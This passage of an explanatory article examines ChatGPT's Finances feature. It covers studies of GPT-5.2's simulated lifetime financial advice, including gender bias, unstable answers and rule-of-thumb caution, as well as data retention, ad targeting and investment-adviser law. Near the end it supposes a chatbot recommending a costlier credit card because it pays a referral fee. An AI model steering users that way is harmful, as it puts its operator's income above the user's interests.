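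The improvement over GPT-5.2 is large, but LifeVal's overall score combines money with many other subjects, so a model could raise its score by getting better at shopping without getting better at retirement planning. According to the Korean summary, OpenAI has not released the full task list or the grading method, so outsiders can't reproduce the scores or compare other companies' models.

### Following a chatbot's advice for life

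Some early independent tests measured whether advice resembled a good answer. *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains* (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen-3-8B, on personal finance examples and tested it on 500 questions. The model beat some larger models by about 3–5% on automatic measures of fluency and likeness to human writing. But the reference answers came from AI, with independent checks. Advice can also closely resemble a reference answer while getting one crucial number wrong.

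Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, instead simulated what would happen to people who followed a chatbot's advice for their whole lives. They asked 1,000 US adults to write what they would tell a chatbot about their finances and ask it how much to spend and how to invest. After removing responses that were too vague or looked AI-written, they gave the remaining 952 to GPT-5.2, OpenAI's latest model at the time.

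The researchers created 1,000 imaginary people who started work at 22 with no savings. Each year, the simulation gave every person a question from a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status, with the figures changed to match the imaginary person's finances. GPT-5.2 answered in up to 200 words, and a smaller model turned the answer into amounts to spend, save and invest. The simulation then drew pay changes, job losses and market returns at random before moving to the next year.

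One question came from a 25-year-old who found it hard to justify spending money and wanted to go out more without sacrificing their savings. The imaginary person was 26, earned $68,810 and had $24,380 saved. GPT-5.2 suggested keeping an emergency fund, investing automatically each payday and setting up a separate account for fun. The smaller model converted this into a plan to spend $44,378 and save $17,845, about 29% of after-tax income. That is a high savings rate for someone who wanted help with spending, though a human reader might have interpreted the advice differently.

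Overall, the advice was better than what the survey respondents were doing. A third of them owned no stocks, and in every age group more than 20% had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. Almost everyone who followed GPT-5.2's advice in the simulation owned stocks, mostly through diversified funds, and had more than $10,000 by age 30. They also reduced the share of their money in stocks from about age 45, as economists generally recommend.

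These gains depend on following the advice for decades. When the researchers applied it to the respondents' real finances for one year, the share who owned stocks rose by only about 5–10 percentage points.

### Where the advice fell short

GPT-5.2 relied heavily on rules of thumb. In the simulation, 31% of its recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%, and more than 98% of withdrawals in retirement were at or below 4% of the person's savings. Human advisers often use the 4% rule too. A retiree with $1 million who follows it withdraws at most $40,000 a year and may die with much of the money unspent.

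The researchers compared this with a standard economic model of how people should spend and save over their lives, which recommended larger withdrawals. To make the model match GPT-5.2's advice, they had to assume that people value next year's spending about 3% more than this year's, when most people value it somewhat less. GPT-5.2's caution isn't necessarily a mistake, since some retirees want to leave money to their children, though few respondents had mentioned this. Choukhmane and colleagues also suggested that a high savings target could help people who tend to fall short.

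The advice about losing a job is harder to defend. GPT-5.2 brought up emergency funds or other ready cash in 84% of its answers, although only 6% of respondents had mentioned the subject. Yet when the imaginary people lost their jobs and their income fell by about half, following its advice meant cutting their spending by about half too and barely using the emergency fund they had built up, even if they had plenty saved.

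GPT-5.2 also rarely told people to rebalance. If stocks rise sharply, a portfolio that started with 60% in stocks might drift to 70% and become riskier than its owner intended. The model tended to advise people on where to put new savings without suggesting changes to their existing investments. Many people already invest this way, so a good adviser could have helped them by recommending rebalancing.

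### Would linked accounts fix this?

Many respondents left out information a planner would need. Their descriptions of their finances averaged 43 words, and only 34% included a dollar amount. Finances can fill some of these gaps from linked accounts, so it might give better advice than GPT-5.2 did in the study.

In one check, the researchers gave GPT-5.2 all the figures the simulation tracked for each person, such as age, income and savings, and asked it for dollar amounts directly. The share of saving rates that were multiples of 10% fell from 31% to about 19%. But people still cut their spending just as much after losing a job, and the model still let their portfolios drift. More complete data therefore seems to reduce the model's use of some rules of thumb without fixing its deeper problems of judgment.

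A more structured question from the researchers helped more. It listed the person's finances, stated assumptions about taxes and investment returns, and asked for advice based on planning over a whole life. GPT-5.2 then recommended more spending in retirement and smaller cuts after a job loss, though it still rarely rebalanced. Few people would write such a question themselves, but an app could do it for them, as Hiro's did in part with its setup questions.

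The researchers got similar results from Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, so the problems were not limited to one model. They did not test GPT-6 or Finances itself, and no independent study of Finances appears to have come out yet. Finances can remember what users tell it, while the simulation treated every question as a new conversation.

### The same question can get different advice

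A chatbot's recommendations are less stable than Hiro's forecasts were. Choukhmane and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 each respondent's question five times. For a typical respondent, the standard deviation across the five answers was $3,220 for recommended yearly spending and 6.5 percentage points for the recommended share of savings in stocks.

Most of this came from the advice itself. When the researchers kept the written advice the same and repeated only the step that turned it into numbers, the figures fell to $335 and 1.6 percentage points.

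Using code for the calculations would not remove this variation, because the model chooses what to recommend before any calculation starts. It might suggest 60% in stocks on Monday and 67% on Tuesday, and a program would correctly calculate the consequences of each. Either could be reasonable, but a user who asks only once won't know how easily the recommendation could have been different.

Rumpf and colleagues also found substantial random variation when they compared AI models with professional advisers and ordinary people, according to Choukmane and colleagues' summary. The models responded much more strongly than the humans did to what people said about their appetite for risk. This is useful if people describe that appetite accurately, but a careless phrase could change the advice more than it should.

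### Do men and women get the same advice?

Choukhmane and colleagues also ran their simulation separately with questions written by men and by women. People had on average about $60,000 (4.1%) less at age 60 with the women's questions than with the men's. They saved nearly the same amount, but GPT-5.2 advised them to keep less of it in stocks.

This gap could come from what women asked or from how the model treated them. To separate the two, the researchers took the 83% of questions that did not reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. They then looked at the recommended share of savings in diversified stock funds:

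- Questions written by women led to a share 0.96 percentage points lower than questions written by men, whichever label the researchers added.
- The label "I am a woman" lowered the share by 0.54 percentage points, whoever had written the question.

About two-thirds of the difference therefore came from the questions. Men more often mentioned stocks and investment strategies, while women more often discussed debt and safe options such as bank deposits. Answering a cautious question cautiously is reasonable, but the label's effect is more troubling because the model gave different advice to people who asked for the same thing.

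For someone with $100,000, the label would move about $540 out of stock funds in a given year, which is much less than the random variation between two answers to the same question. But a bias persists over many questions, while random differences tend to cancel out.

Other AI models have a similar bias. Foltyn and Olsson found an average gender gap of 1.8 percentage points in recommended stock holdings across 33 models, according to Choukhmane and colleagues. Human advisers also give men and women different investment advice, so switching to one may not avoid the problem.

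When the researchers added labels for race instead, they found no clear effect on the advice. The test covered only explicit statements a user might type, so a model could still respond to hints about race in how someone writes or in details saved from earlier conversations.

People's experience with AI made a larger difference. Questions from people who had not recently used AI for financial advice led to about $100,000 less wealth at age 60 than questions from those who had, mainly because GPT-5.2 told them to save less. Questions from people who got at least one answer wrong on a five-question test of financial knowledge led to about $46,000 less than questions from those who got every answer right. The people who most need help may get somewhat worse advice because they don't know what to ask.

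Researchers have found differences in India as well. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026) compared the topics that came up in AI advice for men and women. Credit and debt came up in about 29% of cases for women and 21% for men, while insurance came up in 25% for women and 30% for men. Investment advice came up in almost every case for both. Some differences could be helpful, such as the more frequent mention of government programs to women, since some of those programs may be meant for them.

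### Are people better off?

Choukhmane and colleagues estimated what would happen if people followed the advice, but did not test whether they would. Real users might ignore it, follow it for a few months or sell their stocks the first time the market falls. The 4.1% gender gap and the other lifetime results are forecasts from a simulation, because ChatGPT is too new for anyone to have used it for 40 years.

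Most of the available evidence from real users is self-reported. Plaid found that 64% of consumers who had used AI for their finances said it had made them better at evaluating financial products, and 53% said it helped them manage day-to-day spending, The Next Web reported. Plaid benefits when more people link their accounts to AI tools, and people can feel more in control of their money without being better off financially.

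Research on robo-advisers, which are automated investment services, is more encouraging. Choukhmane and colleagues cite several studies in which these services improved people's financial decisions. But many robo-advisers invest and rebalance their customers' money automatically, while people who use Finances have to carry out its suggestions themselves.

A randomized trial could show whether Finances helps. Researchers would offer it to some people and not others, then compare the two groups' savings and debts a year or two later. OpenAI does not appear to have published such a trial, and Finances has been available to free users only since October, so good evidence on long-term results is probably years away.

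## What happens to users' financial data, and who answers for bad advice?

OpenAI promises to delete a user's bank data within 30 days after the user disconnects it, but conversations about that data stay until the user deletes them. Anyone who loses money by following ChatGPT's advice will probably bear the loss. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not an investment adviser, and no court seems to have decided whether it legally is one.

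### Did OpenAI get Hiro's data?

The Decoder reported that Hiro had promised to delete its customers' records in May. Neither Hiro nor OpenAI appears to have confirmed since then that it did so.

The promise covered records but not what Hiro's staff had learned. If a customer told Hiro about $80,000 in an old retirement account, Hiro could delete that entry. But if the staff noticed that many customers forgot to mention such accounts, they could still use that knowledge, which identifies nobody, to write a better question at OpenAI.

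OpenAI probably got Hiro's in-house tests for new language models along with the code. Neither company has explained where the test questions came from. Any that Hiro's staff made up contain nothing private, but the promise should have covered any they copied from customers' chats.

OpenAI probably handled some Hiro customers' data before it bought the company, because the app ran partly on GPT-5.1 and would have sent some of their messages to OpenAI's servers. Under its standard terms for developers, OpenAI does not train on such data by default and normally deletes it within 30 days, so little of it should remain.

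### What OpenAI keeps

OpenAI's 30-day promise covers the account data that Finances has synced through Plaid. Plaid also deletes the data tied to that connection within 30 days, though it may keep some information if the law allows or requires it. Someone who linked the same bank to other apps has to remove those connections separately.

What ChatGPT wrote about an account stays in the chat history after the user disconnects it. If ChatGPT told a user that they spent $1,620 on restaurants, that figure remains after the transactions are gone. To remove everything, a user has to disconnect Plaid and Experian, delete the saved financial memories, and delete every conversation that contains the figures.

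A court can also override a company's deletion policy. In May 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright lawsuit by The New York Times. OpenAI had to keep saving them until late September. The order predated Finances, but a similar one today could cover conversations about people's bank accounts.

OpenAI applies the same training setting to financial conversations as to a user's other ChatGPT conversations. The setting is on by default for personal accounts, so OpenAI may train on the financial conversations of anyone who has never changed it. In its explanation, OpenAI does not say whether it may also train on synced transactions that never come up in a conversation.

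Users can keep their data out of OpenAI's model training by turning off the setting that allows it or by using a temporary chat. But temporary chats cannot read linked accounts, so they are useful only for general questions or figures that users type in.

### How Claude's rules differ

Anthropic does not train its models on conversations in the Personal Finance hub of its chatbot, Claude, according to its *Introducing Personal Finance in Claude* (2026). Elsewhere in Claude, the user's general privacy settings apply. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Can Now Read Your Bank Accounts*, called this a gap, because someone who pastes a bank statement into an ordinary chat does not get the hub's protection. Chen (2026), in Engadget's *Claude Personal Finance vs. ChatGPT Finances*, identified privacy settings as a difference between the two products.

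| | Finances in ChatGPT | Claude Personal Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions | Whatever history the bank shares | Up to two years |
| Investment holdings | Yes | No, only the account balance |
| Interest rates | If the bank shares them | No |
| Training on finance conversations | Depends on the user's general setting | Not in the hub |
| Ads in the chatbot | On the Free and Go plans | None |

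A ChatGPT user who turns off training gets much the same protection as a Claude user in the hub. The default still matters because many people never look at their settings. Ehsan reported that Plaid found nearly two-thirds of US users who linked accounts to AI assistants had never used a personal finance app that runs on Plaid. Many are probably new to managing this kind of access.

Claude's narrower access is better for privacy but makes some advice harder to give. For example, someone who owes $5,000 on a card at 12% interest and $5,000 on another at 28% should usually put extra money toward the 28% card first. Claude cannot tell from the linked data which card that is, so the user would have to look up the rates and type them in.

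### Could OpenAI use the data to target ads?

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. They appear on the Free and Go plans, whose users have been able to link bank accounts since October. In its report on the May launch, the marketing news site PPC Land (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said whether linked data could influence the ads people see. As of mid-November, OpenAI's help page for Finances still did not mention ads.

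OpenAI has not announced any plan to use the data this way. When it introduced ads, it promised not to sell users' data to advertisers and said that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers. Those commitments would still allow targeting, because OpenAI could choose who sees an ad without giving the advertiser any data. For example, it could show an ad for debt consolidation only to people with more than $5,000 in card debt. The lender would not get their names from OpenAI, but it could guess that anyone who clicked was in debt.

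As of PPC Land's report, OpenAI excluded financial advertisers in sensitive or regulated fields. The policy kept out the companies that would most want to target people by income or debt, but OpenAI could change it. It has a strong incentive to do so, since ChatGPT's ads reached $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks of launch.

### How safe is the link?

Read-only access prevents ChatGPT from withdrawing a user's money, but it doesn't hide the user's data from someone who breaks into their ChatGPT account. Diana Kelley, chief information security officer at Noma Security, told The Record in *Experts warn of privacy risks as AI firms looks to connect* that an intruder might find a user's balances, debts, goals and financial history in one place. A thief who knows which bank holds someone's mortgage and when the payment is due can write a convincing scam email.

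Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, warned in the same article that a single platform holding so much financial data is an attractive target. The article does not include a direct reply from OpenAI, but it describes the safeguards in OpenAI's announcement, such as letting users disconnect accounts and delete memories.

OpenAI also recommends multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at sign-in, but users have to turn it on themselves. Kelley advised users to do so and to delete chats and memories they no longer need.

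Banks are more worried about software that signs in as the customer. Bank of America recently warned customers not to share their banking passwords with AI assistants, Keverenge reported. ChatGPT and Claude connect to accounts through Plaid, so neither needs the password. In November, Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reported that major banks were moving to keep AI agents out of customers' accounts, and that lawyers thought this could lead to litigation.

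Using Plaid means trusting another company with the data. In 2022, Plaid settled a class action for $58 million after customers accused it of collecting more bank data than their apps needed. Plaid denied wrongdoing.

### The unfinished rule on bank data

A federal rule that would have settled some of these questions is not in force. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial regulation law, gives Americans a right to electronic copies of their financial data, under rules the CFPB must write. The agency's rule, completed in October 2024, would have required banks to share data for free with any app the customer authorized.

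The rule also let apps collect and use only the data they reasonably needed to provide the service the customer had asked for, and it required them to renew the customer's permission every year. They could not sell the data or use it for targeted advertising. They could use it to improve that service, but training a general-purpose language model on it might have broken the rule.

Banks sued immediately. The CFPB later decided to rewrite the rule, and in October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky barred the agency from enforcing the original while it did so. Without that order, the largest banks would have had to comply from 30 June 2026, about six weeks after OpenAI released Finances.

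The main dispute is over fees for access to customers' data. In August, PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) reported that the CFPB was moving ahead with lifting the ban on charging other companies for this access. The Trump administration was then reviewing the proposal, according to Berry's *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule* (2026). On 14 August, before the CFPB had published the proposal, Berry's *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026) reported that experts expected either banks or financial technology companies to sue, depending on the fees it allowed.

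Bank fees could affect who gets to use Finances. JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, agreed with Plaid in September 2025 on what Plaid would pay for access to customer data. At a hypothetical fee of $1 a month for each linked account, a user with four accounts would cost OpenAI or Plaid $48 a year. OpenAI could absorb that for someone who pays $240 a year for Plus, but it would have to cover free users from ads or other income.

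### Who counts as an investment adviser?

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines an investment adviser as a person or company in the business of advising others, for compensation, on what securities are worth or whether to buy, sell or hold them. Securities include stocks, bonds and shares in funds.

In 1987 guidance that is still widely used, the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US securities regulator, read "compensation" as any economic benefit, not only a fee for advice. A ChatGPT subscription could therefore count, and perhaps so could the ad income from a free user.

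The law excludes lawyers, accountants, engineers and teachers from the definition if their investment advice is incidental to their profession, but it has no similar exclusion for software companies. The exclusion that would suit OpenAI best is for publishers of genuine newspapers, magazines and financial publications "of general and regular circulation".

The Supreme Court interpreted the publisher's exclusion in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The SEC had revoked the registration of Christopher Lowe's advisory firm after he was convicted of offenses that included taking a client's money. He kept publishing newsletters that recommended stocks, and the SEC sued to stop him. The Court ruled for Lowe because his newsletters offered the same genuine commentary to every subscriber and he did not time them to particular market events. It distinguished such newsletters from advice tailored to a particular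 client's needs.

An investment adviser has a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in the client's interest. The SEC divides it into a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. To meet the duty of care, an adviser must understand the client's finances and goals well enough to give suitable advice. Under the duty of loyalty, an adviser must not put its own interests first and must disclose conflicts of interest clearly enough for the client to agree to them.

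SEC staff confirmed in 2017 that robo-advisers, which give advice through software, owe these duties like any other adviser. The company that runs the software is responsible.

### Three answers from a chatbot

Suppose a user with linked accounts asks ChatGPT for a budget, and it suggests spending at most $450 a month on restaurants and moving $200 into a savings account. This is not investment advice under the 1940 law, because neither restaurant meals nor ordinary bank deposits are securities. It is still personal financial advice, and someone who follows a bad budget can miss a rent payment.

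The user then asks what an index fund is. ChatGPT explains that such a fund holds all or most of the stocks in a market index, usually charges low fees, and can still lose value. The answer is about securities, but it does not recommend any action. It would be much the same for anyone who asked, like a magazine article or a textbook. OpenAI has a good argument that general explanations like this do not make it an adviser.

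That argument weakens if ChatGPT also tells the user to put 70% of their savings into index funds. The SEC's 1987 guidance treats a recommendation to put a certain percentage into mutual funds as specific investment advice, even if it names no fund. People often ask chatbots how much to invest, and in the simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues, GPT-5.2's answers were specific enough for another model to convert into percentages.

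Finally, suppose the user has $60,000 of a $100,000 portfolio in Ford shares, and ChatGPT uses their account data to recommend selling half of those shares. This closely fits the definition of investment advice because it recommends selling a named security based on one person's holdings. The publisher's exclusion would be hard to apply because ChatGPT wrote the answer for a single reader. If OpenAI regularly gives such answers, it may be acting as an investment adviser.

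OpenAI could respond that it provides a general tool and that users decide what to ask and whether to act. It could also argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's answers as speech. Three justices in *Lowe* would have decided the case on free speech grounds, but they were considering a newsletter written by a person for the public.

OpenAI seems aware of the line. It says Finances can help users review how they have divided their investments, and that for other decisions Finances offers information for thinking through tradeoffs. But the legal test depends on the answers ChatGPT gives, and ChatGPT may not keep to that description when a user asks directly whether to sell.

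Claude is less likely to produce the Ford answer unprompted because it cannot see the user's holdings. Anthropic says the feature is not designed to give investment advice. EconoTimes reported that the company is also exploring work with licensed professionals and regulated financial firms. This might let Anthropic offer more without becoming an adviser itself.

### What regulators and courts have said

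US regulators have mostly addressed financial firms that use AI. FINRA, which oversees brokers, warned in the generative AI section of its December 2025 annual oversight report that AI agents might act beyond what a user had authorized. The report was for FINRA's member firms, which do not include OpenAI.

In 2023, the SEC proposed a stricter rule that would have made brokers and investment advisers eliminate or neutralize conflicts of interest in the technology they use to guide investors. The agency withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The rule would have applied to OpenAI only if OpenAI counted as a broker or adviser.

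Ridhi Shetty, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told The Record that ChatGPT does not have professional advisers' obligations to protect clients' privacy and act in their best interests. Florida also raised privacy in a June 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI, citing the company's collection of financial and other data, PPC Land reported.

ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia and lost in May 2025, partly because OpenAI had warned users about mistakes and the journalist had not believed the claim. Someone who loses money by following bad financial advice is in a different position, because they did believe what they were told.

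### What a disclaimer can do

OpenAI's help page for Finances says ChatGPT "is not a fiduciary, registered investment adviser, broker-dealer, tax preparer, or law firm". It adds that users are responsible for their financial decisions and should consult a professional before making any with legal, tax or investment consequences.

This warning could help OpenAI if a user sues for negligence. OpenAI could argue, as it did against Walters, that it told people not to rely on the answers alone. A warning is more persuasive if it appears next to the advice than if it is only on a help page that few users read.

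But whether a company is an adviser under the Advisers Act depends on what it does, even if it denies being one. The Act also voids any agreement to waive its protections, so users could not give up the fiduciary duty by accepting OpenAI's terms. The statement that ChatGPT is not "registered" is factual, but a court could reject the legal conclusion that it is "not a fiduciary."

A disclaimer also does not excuse misleading promises. In 2022, the CFPB penalized Digit for telling customers that it would never transfer more than they could afford, and the agency did not need to treat Digit as an investment adviser to do so. The CFPB has authority over some companies that give individual financial advice, which might include budgeting help from a chatbot. However, it has brought far fewer cases since early 2025.

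Even if a court treated OpenAI as an investment adviser, a user might recover very little under the 1940 law. The Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that clients who sue under it can cancel the contract and get back what they paid, but cannot claim damages for their losses. A Plus subscriber who lost $50,000 might get back $240 for a year's subscription. To recover the $50,000, they would have to rely on state law, for example by proving that OpenAI was negligent.

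OpenAI's terms of use have limited its liability to $100 or what the user paid over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater, and required most US users to go to arbitration instead of court. A judge or arbitrator might refuse to enforce the limit in a serious case, but the user would have to argue for that first.

### When advice leads to a partner's product

Advice is more likely to be biased when the company giving it can earn money if the user follows it. OpenAI plans to let users apply for recommended credit cards inside ChatGPT, with Intuit's help. Intuit's Credit Karma makes much of its money from lenders when people take out the cards and loans it suggests. OpenAI has not said whether it would receive a share of such payments.

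Suppose a user carries a $3,000 card balance and could switch to either of two cards. One charges 18% interest and pays no referral fee, and the other charges 24% and pays $200 to whoever refers the customer. The second card would cost the user about $180 more a year, but a company that collects referral fees would earn more by recommending it. If ChatGPT mentioned only the second card, the user would have trouble noticing the omission.

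This problem existed before chatbots. Many budgeting apps earn referral fees, as Ehsan noted. In 2022, the FTC accused Credit Karma of telling people they were "pre-approved" for cards when almost a third of applicants for many of these offers were turned down. Credit Karma agreed to pay $3 million. A chatbot could make such offers more persuasive by explaining why a card seems to suit the user's spending.

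The Advisers Act requires an adviser who recommends a fund to disclose a payment from the fund's manager, but it does not require a chatbot that recommends a credit card to disclose a payment from the card company, because a credit card is not a security. The FTC and the CFPB can act against deceptive recommendations, usually after customers have signed up.

Anthropic has avoided this conflict so far by keeping sponsored recommendations out of Claude Personal Finance and offering no cards, loans or savings accounts of its own. OpenAI could reduce the conflict by showing any referral fee beside the recommendation, along with the cheapest suitable card that pays OpenAI no fee.
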